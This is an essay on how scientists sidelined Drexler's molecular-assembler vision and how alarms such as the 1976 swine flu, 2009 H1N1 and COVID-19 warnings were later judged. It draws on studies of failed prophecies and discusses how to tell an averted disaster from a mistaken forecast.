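*Engines of Creation* resembles a millenarian text in its content, since it predicts that everything will be transformed and that the result will be ruin or something close to paradise. But Drexler opened his ideas to scientific criticism. He had published the basic idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, and in 1992 he turned his doctoral thesis into *Nanosystems*, a technical book detailed enough for others to challenge. He later called for an independent scientific review of the whole idea.

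### How scientists took over the word

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, trace how American scientists first used this vision and then disowned it. The two Finnish management scholars interviewed 16 participants, including scientists, officials and futurists. They also read 52 issues of a futurist newsletter, 262 news items from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 newspaper articles, covering 1986 to 2005. They acknowledge that the interviewees spoke with hindsight and that the newsletter gave one side's view. The order of events is fairly secure because the documents come from different camps, but the motives are harder to establish.

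Until the early 1990s, the word "nanotechnology" was used mostly by futurists. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to inform the public about assemblers, and they ran conferences and published a newsletter. Many newspaper articles on nanotechnology were reviews of science-fiction novels. The few scientists who had heard of Drexler's idea thought it was science fiction, and hardly any of them tried to refute it. When *Whole Earth Review* ran a critique by Garfinkel (1990), a science journalist with a degree in chemistry, the magazine remarked that nobody had publicly asked before whether Drexler's idea could work.

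Meanwhile, "nanotechnology" was acquiring another meaning. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology and defined it by size alone, as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. Much ordinary chemistry and physics fits that definition. Drexler's followers complained about this "broader, British meaning", but it suited scientists, who could use the word without endorsing the idea of assemblers.

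Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, did more than any other scientist to promote nanotechnology. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cages of carbon atoms. Smalley had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He gave keynote talks at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. In June 1999 he told Congress, "We are about to enter a golden new era."

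Physicists, chemists and engineers needed something to be excited about because their funding was stagnating while Congress was on course to double the budget for biomedical research. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to interest politicians in the physical sciences, and a physicist admitted to them that researchers who wanted the money had engaged in hype "way beyond Drexler". In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which grew into a research programme worth billions of dollars. In his speech he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Feynman's lecture had been largely forgotten until Drexler presented it in his 1981 paper as the origin of his own idea, so Clinton was repeating Drexler's history of the field.

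Peterson wrote in 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and her fellow futurists began to call their goal "molecular manufacturing" instead of "nanotechnology". The futurists received no government money from the initiative.

### The "lunatic fringe"

Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity, and that some research should stop. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, and newspapers around the world covered the essay.

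Researchers ignored it at first. Foresight responded by publishing safety guidelines, which most researchers also ignored. By November, scientists were pushing back at conferences, and Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford University, told *Science* that "the research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe."

Public alarm continued to grow. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on new technologies, repeated some of the futurists' fears in a report. Prince Charles and others then voiced concern. Scientists remembered the European backlash against genetically modified crops and worried that their own work could provoke a similar one.

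Granqvist and Laurila present *Prey* as part of the pressure that made scientists draw a clear line, but they date the novel a year too early. Block made his remark two years before the novel came out, and Smalley had dismissed the futurist vision in written testimony to Congress in 1999, before Joy's essay. The scare cannot have started the rejection, though it made scientists much louder and more organised about it. The dates also weaken the Foresight Institute's explanation that Joy's essay threatened government funding and Smalley attacked Drexler to protect it. Smalley certainly wanted the funding, but he had been sceptical of self-replicating machines before anyone threatened it.

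The clearest evidence of self-interest concerns an industry group. In 2003 Congress was drafting a law to fund nanotechnology, and one version ordered a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was technically feasible. The final version said "molecular self-assembly" instead, which chemists had already achieved. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, denied any "devious cabal" and called the ideas of Drexler's supporters "comic relief". If he was right about the ideas, a study could have shown it at little expense, but he may have feared that an official study would make them look respectable whatever it found.

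Officials also stopped inviting the futurists. Peterson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing in April 2003, where long-term dangers dominated the discussion. When the government held a large workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology that December, no futurists took part.

### Drexler against Smalley

That same month *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about whether an assembler is physically possible.

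Smalley had made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, and he assumed that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to hold each one. Fingers are made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the site of the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may stay attached.

Drexler opened the exchange by accusing Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. His assemblers would take hold of small reactive molecules, not single atoms, bring them to the right spot and let them react there. The atoms in each molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so they need nothing else to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers, he wrote, and so would assemblers. For example, he thought a machine could add carbon to an object by using its arm to push a carbon-bearing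 molecule into a strained bond on the surface, twisting the molecule by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the arm, and pulling away to break the other.

Smalley replied that controlling a reactive molecule would take even more fingers than controlling a single atom, because several of the molecule's atoms have to be controlled during the reaction. He then argued that the comparison with enzymes created a dilemma. If an assembler contained enzymes, it could do precise chemistry, but it would need water, nutrients and a way to replace worn-out parts, and it could make only things that are stable in water. Living things can't make steel, titanium or a crystal of silicon, so an assembler that depended on enzymes could not build a laser or a computer memory. If the assembler worked without water, it would require a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked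 Drexler to describe it.

Drexler chose the dry option. He described a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and mechanical arms, and with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In a flask, molecules collide at random, and a chemist relies on differences in reactivity to make the right parts join. Drexler argued that the factory's arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by bringing together only the parts meant to join. Holding molecules in the best position for repeated collisions would also speed up the reaction, he argued, much as a catalyst does. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details and said it had withstood ten years of scientific scrutiny.

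In the final reply, Smalley compared chemistry to love, writing that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that for a reaction to go as planned, all the atoms involved must follow one particular path out of a vast number, and an arm that can move in only a few directions cannot steer them along it. Pushing would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". He had given a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read the best 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

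### What the letters settled

Drexler and Smalley did agree that a machine could not build things by gripping one atom at a time with tiny fingers. Drexler had never proposed this, so Smalley's best-known objections did not apply to Drexler's design.

Smalley's later argument is much better. Drexler's plan needs a large set of reactions in which holding the molecules in position is enough to produce the intended result, and somebody has to show this for each one. Smalley gave no calculation to show that few reactions work this way, and Drexler described no experiment to show that many do. Drexler's remark about ten years of scrutiny is weaker evidence than it seems, because most scientists had ignored the idea.

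Smalley also overstated the limits of enzymes. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review for Congress, points out that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment. It also describes a 2000 experiment in which researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms, to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. Mechanical control therefore works for at least one reaction, though nobody knew in 2003 whether it would work for hundreds.

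Smalley concluded that Drexler, by giving no working strategy, had implicitly conceded that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow. Lacking a plan for a machine doesn't prove that the machine is impossible, and a scientist who thinks it does will reject some correct ideas. *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about critics who call the idea pseudoscience because nobody has seen such a machine. They would do better to look for a mistake in the physics, as Smalley at least did. The children's fear cannot help to decide whether assemblers are possible, because whether they had reason to be afraid depends on the answer.

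The magazine's format made the disagreement look simpler than it was. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that both men used the magazine to draw the boundaries of the field, and that its staff also used the two men. The staff presented a complicated set of uncertainties as two opposing views, which attracted readers and influenced research policy. Kaplan and Radin call such outlets "para-scientific" because they borrow authority from the scientific journals they are close to but also write for other audiences. The letters support this account. The magazine asked whether assemblers were possible, yes or no, and the exchange left out the views of a chemist who expected some positional chemistry to work but doubted that anyone could run a factory on it. Because Smalley wrote last, Drexler could not use the magazine to answer the charge about the children.

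The magazine later printed eight letters about the exchange. In the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Ralph Merkle, an ally of Drexler, counts five that supported molecular manufacturing, one that opposed it and two that seemed sceptical. Eight letters chosen by editors can't show what readers as a whole thought, but they suggest that the matter was less settled among readers than Smalley's tone implied.

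### From nanobots to nanoparticles

Scientists who rejected grey goo still had to address risk, and they turned to the materials that laboratories were already making. A carbon particle a few nanometres across can behave differently in the body from a lump of carbon. At the April 2003 hearing, the chemist Vicki Colvin spoke about the effects of fullerenes and nanotubes on health and the environment. A Greenpeace report that July also set aside the doomsday scenarios and discussed risks closer to current science.

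Researchers could start work on nanoparticle toxicity at once. They can expose cells or animals to a measured dose of particles and observe the effects, and a regulator can use the results to set a limit. Nobody can run a comparable test on an assembler, because none exists. Studies of whether nanotubes damage lungs left open the earlier question of whether assemblers could get loose.

Drexler was changing his account as well. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and that systems without them would be simpler and more efficient. The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented this as an admission, though it added that runaway replicators remained possible under the laws of physics. Drexler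 (2004), who had started the talk of grey goo himself, complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that it had distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between countries to develop the technology.

The change was smaller than the press release suggested. Drexler had already described desktop factories in *Nanosystems*, and he told Smalley that such factories could build more factories, so production could still grow exponentially. He gave up the free-living assembler that feeds itself from its surroundings. A factory fixed to a bench could not consume the environment in this way, because it depends on its owner for power and raw materials.

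Drexler revised his claim in a physics journal and said which part of it was no longer needed, whereas believers in Nibiru had quietly moved a failed date. The motives of his institute, Foresight, were more mixed. Peterson told its supporters in January 2004 that "close watchers of our message may notice a shift toward beneficial uses", and she and Drexler both said that Foresight had to play down self-replication to be taken seriously. In 2005 it relaunched with the mission of ensuring that nanotechnology was put to beneficial use. An outsider could not easily tell how much of this shift came from a belief that the danger was smaller and how much from finding it inconvenient to mention.

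### Whether anyone can build one

The official study went ahead under the new wording. A committee of the National Research Council held a workshop in February 2005 and published its conclusions the next year. It quickly answered Congress's question by finding that molecular self-assembly is plainly feasible, since manufacturers already use it every day to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether people could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision, which was close to the study the lobbyists had wanted to prevent.

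Self-assembly alone would not be enough, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If a product has n joins and each fails with a small probability e, then

chance of a perfect product = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

If each join has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a product with a million joins comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one with ten million joins only about one time in 20,000. A factory of Drexler's kind would therefore have to avoid or repair errors at every stage, as living cells do, while working very fast and wasting almost no energy. Drexler had published arguments that all this was achievable. The committee accepted that they relied on established science, but found them hard to evaluate because so few of the key steps had been demonstrated. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted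 at this time".

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to then-current studies of space elevators that would climb a cable into orbit. People reached space by rocket 58 years after that paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison is fair, since Drexler's idea breaks no known physical law but might or might not ever work. The committee recommended funding experiments to connect the theory to things people could make. It supported neither Smalley's claim that the idea was impossible nor Drexler's confidence in it.

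The position is roughly the same twenty years later. As Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* puts it, Drexler's nanobots have never "seen the light of day", and public attention moved on to artificial intelligence. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would help to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, but in 2026 there is no sign of this. The failed forecast is evidence against Kurzweil's timing more than against the feasibility of a molecular assembler, since governments and companies have spent little on trying to build one. Chemists have made more progress with biological molecules, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Drexler listed protein engineering among his starting points in his second letter to Smalley, who thought this kind of chemistry could produce little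 beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

### What scientists gained and lost

Public funding for nanotechnology research rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union. The American programme began before most of the attacks on Drexler, and his vision had helped win support for it, so excluding him did not secure the funding. At most, his exclusion protected the funding from a public backlash. No such backlash stopped the research, but nobody knows whether one would have done so if scientists had answered him more politely. The move towards nanoparticles was a clearer benefit because it gave regulators hazards they could measure.

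It is also doubtful that there was much of a field to protect. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that nanotechnology was not really a new scientific field. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that the term was so broad that "failure is not an option", and most researchers it covered went on calling themselves chemists or physicists. Without an agreed subject, the community could not easily exclude someone by pointing to established results, as astronomers could, so it relied more on the standing of its members.

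Block's remark and Modzelewski's insults showed the public that respectable people did not discuss assemblers, but gave no reason to think assemblers were impossible. By the time the National Research Council reported that the question of whether they were possible was open, officials had stopped inviting the people who wanted to discuss it. Scientists may have been right to doubt Drexler, and most were probably right to work on other things. But a dismissal that rests mainly on scientists' standing is weak evidence against an idea. Smalley's chemical argument was stronger evidence, and testing it required years of experiments, so a final letter could not settle it.

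Exclusion did not change the popular picture much either. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that grey goo stayed in the public mind, partly because scientists kept promising a revolution and used "self-replication" in a technical sense that laypeople could not distinguish from Drexler's. They have weak evidence for this conclusion, because they studied documents and interviews rather than public opinion, and newspaper coverage did shift towards business and science after 2000. But the fear survived in some places. In 2011, extremists in Mexico who cited grey goo were sending bombs to nanotechnology researchers, seven years after Drexler had written that manufacturing did not need free replicators.

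## After an alarm that does not come true: pandemic warnings since 1976

Nobody has built an assembler, so Drexler's warning remains untested. Influenza experts, by contrast, raised the alarm about a pandemic in 1976 and again in 2009, and both times far fewer people died than they had feared. Sociologists have long had an unflattering theory about how people behave when their alarms do not come true.

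### What believers do when a prophecy fails

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined her group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when no flood came, Martin announced a new message, that God had called it off because the group had spread so much light. Followers who had been avoiding the press began to call reporters. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. They argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot easily drop it, and that winning converts eases the discomfort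 because a belief seems truer when more people share it.

Later researchers mostly failed to find this. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) describes a Baha'i sect in Montana whose leader, Leland Jensen, had predicted a nuclear war at 5.55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter fallout shelters. The sect met every condition Festinger and his colleagues had set: its members were convinced, had made sacrifices for their belief and supported one another, and the prediction was specific and plainly failed. The researchers waited in the shelters with them. The hour passed almost without comment, some members went out to dinner, and afterwards both conviction and recruiting fell. An earlier study (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) followed a Pentecostal group in which 103 people stayed underground for 42 days awaiting a nuclear attack. They came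 out with their faith intact but did not try to convert anyone.

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, thought that believers more often reinterpret a failed prophecy than preach harder. They decide the event did happen, but invisibly. When the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, failed to give birth to a promised child in 1814, a follower explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Believers may also say they had the date wrong or that somebody interfered, two responses Melton took from the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt.

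The original case is no longer reliable evidence either. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Her leading follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had published her prophecy in a magazine, and Martin had clashed with the police over her work with high-school students. The psychologists also classified similar visits inconsistently. A cemetery-plot salesman heard over an hour of doctrine in early December, which they treated as part of a period of little preaching. They presented an hour and a half with an airman on 18 December as vigorous preaching.

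The observers also influenced the group. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing faith, then came back into the house and said his doubts were gone. Martin at once began to write the message saying that the flood had been cancelled. The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected saucermen to pick her up.

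Kelly goes a little too far in saying that every major claim in the book is false. Members did defend the new message for some days, and Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that their commitment to UFOs deepened, and that flaws in one study do not refute cognitive dissonance. He and Kelly can both be right, because Martin gave up the prediction but kept the worldview that had produced it.

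Scholars had also concluded from later cases that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. In a separate paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that this conclusion reflects survivorship bias, and that the most common outcome is that the group dissolves. Suppose that 100 groups experience a failed prophecy and only 20 survive. If scholars find half of the survivors but only 5% of the groups that dissolved, they will study ten groups that survived and four that dissolved, and conclude that 71% survive.

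So some groups survive a failed prophecy, and these often reinterpret it, but a burst of new preaching is uncommon. The excuses are more relevant here than the preaching, because scientists can make them too. An expert whose predicted pandemic has not arrived can say that the date was wrong, that prevention worked, or that the pandemic did come in some technical sense. Any of these explanations may be true, so someone has to check them.

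### Fort Dix and the swine flu vaccine

In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that one reason for haste was that manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

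On 13 March Sencer proposed vaccinating the entire population, arguing in his memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) quotes a note in which the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

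No second outbreak came. Vaccination began in October all the same, and doctors soon reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, in people who had had the vaccine. Some cases occur in any population, so epidemiologists compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people. They found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. With 45 million vaccinated, that makes

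45,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 450 extra cases.

*Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, an article in the medical trade press, gives a reported 25 deaths among several hundred cases. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard, estimated one death in two million vaccinations, which implies about 22 deaths. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The following February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer, and he later commissioned an inquiry from Neustadt and Fineberg.

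### Making the vaccine and giving it

The inquest's main criticism was that Sencer had tied the decision to make a vaccine to the decision to inject people with it. The government had about two weeks to make the first decision, because of the eggs needed to grow the vaccine, but months to make the second. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg say Sencer could have made the injections depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised on vaccination, had asked what evidence would make officials change course, but nobody answered him.

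They also recommended that officials publish the assumptions behind a decision and attach probabilities to them. The doctors involved had proudly refused to do this. They told Ford that a pandemic was a strong possibility of unknown probability. That was as true in August, after six months without a case, as it had been in March, so Ford never had a reason to reconsider.

Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist on the advisory committee, said it had considered four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. The committee reasoned that the public would suffer avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This treated a programme without a pandemic as harmless, but the country ended up with exactly that, and patients were paralysed. The CDC also lost credibility, and Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would accuse it of crying wolf the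 next time it was right.

Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong. In 2006 he and Millar still held that with lives at stake "it is better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". The numbers partly support them. Suppose that a pandemic would kill one unvaccinated person in 2,500, roughly the American toll in 1957, and that the vaccine protects completely. A vaccine that kills one person in two million saves more lives than it costs if

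chance of a pandemic > (1/2,000,000) ÷ (1/2,500) = 1/800.

Hardly anyone in 1976 would have put the chance that low, so vaccination was better than doing nothing. But the government could also have made the vaccine and stockpiled it. Vaccinating early would have saved more lives than stockpiling only if a pandemic spread faster than doctors could vaccinate. Officials in sceptical states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak. Sencer feared that this would be too slow, and he may have been right, given how fast influenza spreads. By the autumn, though, no one had detected the virus for more than half a year, and the case for waiting was much stronger than in March.

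### The pandemic of 2009

Fineberg later had to judge another influenza alarm. In April 2009 laboratories identified a new H1N1 virus in patients in California and Mexico, and on 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. At the time, "pandemic" referred to how far a disease had spread, not how deadly it was, as *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains. Margaret Chan, who led WHO, said the same day that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity. But many governments had contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration triggered spending suited to a severe disease. By tying the purchases to the declaration, officials had again combined two decisions they could have made separately.

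In 2005, WHO estimated that the next pandemic would kill between 2 million and 7.4 million people. In July 2009, Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, published a planning range for Britain, and in August President Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario for the United States. The table compares these figures and the one from 1976 with what happened.

| Place and year | Deaths that officials projected or planned for | Deaths |
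|---|---|---|
| United States, 1976 | 1,000,000 | 1 from the virus; about 25 after vaccination |
| Britain, 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 | 457 |
| United States, 2009 | 30,000 to 90,000 | About 12,500 (estimate) |
| World, 2009 | 2 to 7.4 million | 18,500 confirmed; about 284,000 (estimate) |

The planners called most of these figures scenarios, not forecasts. Still, the British toll fell below even the bottom of Donaldson's range, so the range was wrong. The confirmed world total is much too low, because few of the people who died had been tested. The higher estimate comes from Dawood and colleagues (2012), who put the plausible range at 152,000 to 575,000 deaths and found that about 80% of the dead were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza kills mostly older people.

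The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has an assembly of national parliamentarians (PACE). Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, put a motion entitled "Faked Pandemics" before it. The British MP Flynn (2010) investigated and charged in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* that WHO and national authorities had distorted public health priorities. In a press release, PACE (2010) announced "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the danger, and spoke of wasted money and unjustified fear. Flynn called it "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*. The Assembly adopted a resolution making similar criticisms in June 2010.

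The critics had two good points about WHO's conduct. It had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and the *British Medical Journal* reported that scientists who wrote earlier WHO guidance had taken fees from companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines. WHO's website had said for years that a pandemic would bring enormous numbers of deaths, until staff removed the phrase in May 2009, a month before WHO declared a pandemic. To a suspicious reader, the removal looked like Melton's reinterpretation, in which a prophecy comes true because someone has changed its meaning.

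WHO had already commissioned an outside review, chaired by Fineberg. His committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. The formal definition of a pandemic in WHO's plans had always been based on spread, and the phrase on the website had contradicted it. But the committee faulted WHO for having no consistent way to measure severity, for keeping its advisers' names secret, and for responding badly to fair criticism. It also warned that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic". Fineberg's committee was more persuasive than Flynn on whether there had been a pandemic, since a new virus had spread around the world. Flynn was largely right about severity, although the phrase "never really was" is hard to apply to a pandemic that killed some 284,000 people.

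Officials acted on part of this. WHO later dropped the rigid phases that had triggered the vaccine contracts and began to assess severity separately. European researchers, remembering 1976, had also watched for Guillain-Barré syndrome from the start. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* reports that, in data from seven countries, vaccination was associated with about twice the usual risk of this very rare disease after adjustment. Doctors in Finland and Sweden found an unexpected harm, narcolepsy in some children and adolescents who had received one of the vaccines. Governments were slower to follow Fineberg's more expensive advice to create a $100 million emergency fund. WHO got one only in 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

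### Averted or mistaken

Public health officials often complain of a "preparedness paradox". When preparation succeeds, little happens, and people conclude that it was unnecessary. The complaint is valid but limited. We would expect a quiet outcome whether officials had averted a disaster or there had been no danger, so we cannot tell which was the case from the outcome alone.

That also makes the paradox a convenient excuse. Dorothy Martin used it this way when she announced that her followers' goodness had prevented the flood, a claim nobody could check. Researchers can usually check whether a public health measure worked, because the two explanations predict different evidence apart from the final outcome.

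| What to look at | If people averted a disaster | If the forecast was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard itself | It appeared, as strong as forecast | It never appeared, or was weaker |
| Timing | It receded after people acted | It receded before they acted |
| Places that did less | They suffered more | They did about as well |
| Lifting the measures | The danger returned | Nothing happened |

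By these tests, the 1976 warning was a mistaken forecast. The virus disappeared from Fort Dix in February, eight months before the first vaccinations, and it did not spread in countries that vaccinated nobody. In 2009 the virus did appear, but most countries got their vaccine at or after the peak of the autumn wave. Poland bought no vaccine and reported about 180 deaths, fewer per head than Britain. This comparison is weak evidence because countries test and count differently, but together with the late arrival of vaccine elsewhere, it suggests that the virus was simply milder than planners had assumed.

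SARS, which killed 774 people in 2003, is a good example of a disaster averted. It was clearly dangerous, killing about one in ten of the people it infected. Hospitals stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. When Toronto hospitals relaxed their precautions that May, believing the outbreak was over, it came back and they had to stop it again.

The COVID-19 warnings are harder to judge because everyone changed their behaviour at once. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. Nobody could observe that outcome, but more than 1.1 million Americans died in spite of lockdowns and vaccines, so the American projection was at least the right order of magnitude. Britain's public inquiry said in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented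 about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That figure also comes from a model, so anyone who distrusts Ferguson's projection has much the same reason to distrust this one. Infections rose again when people resumed contact, which is better evidence that the measures had worked.

### Influenza experts as prophets

The anthropologist Carlo Caduff did fieldwork among influenza researchers and health officials in New York. In *The Pandemic Perhaps* (2015), he argued that leading experts spoke as prophets. They announced that a pandemic was certain, could not say when it would come or how bad it would be, and asked people to prepare based on a vision that went beyond their evidence. In his account, faith and reason supported each other, and he did not accuse the experts of fraud or of abandoning science. When a pandemic failed to arrive, that became an argument for preparing harder.

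The microbiologist Edwin Kilbourne fits this description rather well. On 13 February 1976 he warned in the *New York Times* that pandemics come every 11 years. The same day he learned that the Fort Dix virus was on its way to his laboratory. He later advised Ford, and was almost the only expert who thought a pandemic more likely than not. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006), he acknowledged the prediction and still defended what he called his "unyielding position" in favour of immediate vaccination. He had inferred the cycle from a handful of dates, and by the usual count the next pandemic came in 2009, 41 years after the previous one. Yet Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, note that supposed evidence of a cycle had added to the concern about the recruits.

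Experts did not have to talk this way. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about four in a hundred years. If the yearly chance is 4% and each year is independent of the last, then

chance of at least one in ten years = 1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup> = 34%.

By this calculation, a pandemic is never "due", a word the *New York Times* used in 2005, because a long gap since the last one does not raise the chance of another in the next year. Unlike "not if, but when", which can never turn out wrong, a forecast of 34% can also turn out to be too high or too low over a few decades.

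COVID-19 came four years after Caduff's book, and some earlier warnings had been very good. In 2007 Vincent Cheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong called the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the trade in wild mammals for food, a "time bomb". Whether that trade started COVID-19 is still disputed. In 2015 WHO included coronavirus diseases such as SARS among its research priorities. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had warned in 2005 that a pandemic would break supply chains and leave hospitals short of masks and ventilators, as COVID-19 did. Fineberg's committee was also right that the world was ill-prepared.

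Other warnings were inaccurate. Most planners expected influenza, and Britain's inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, but both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per head than many countries ranked below them. A month before the ranking, an international board set up by WHO and the World Bank had warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. WHO estimates 14.9 million deaths for the first two years of COVID-19. In 2005 a UN official said that H5N1 bird flu could cause 5 to 150 million deaths. By August 2025 it had caused 990 known human infections and 475 deaths. H5N1 remains a danger, but after twenty years of urgent warnings the predicted pandemic has not yet happened.

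Caduff was therefore right about the way many experts talked. COVID-19 does not change that, because a warning that specified neither a date nor a pathogen was bound to come true eventually, but the pandemic did show that the hazard was real. The specific warnings deserve more credit than the general ones because they could have proved wrong. The experts also asked for ordinary things, such as vaccine factories, masks and laboratories, and did not promise a better world afterwards. In a 2020 essay, Caduff argued that the extraordinary thing was the response to the virus, and that mathematical models and nervous reporting had made extreme measures seem normal. This is a serious argument about lockdowns, but it does not show that the warnings were mistaken.

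### Whether being right earned trust

France shows how a pandemic that proves milder than feared can weaken trust in vaccines and preparation for the next pandemic. In 2009 its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but only about 6 million people took it. Peretti-Watel and colleagues (2013) found that the share of French adults with unfavourable views of vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The government let its reserve of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to 117 million by early 2020, partly for budgetary reasons and partly because nobody wanted to be mocked for overpreparing, as Bachelot had been. When COVID-19 arrived and nurses had no masks, commentators who had mocked her began to praise her foresight, and in July 2020 she returned to government as minister of culture.

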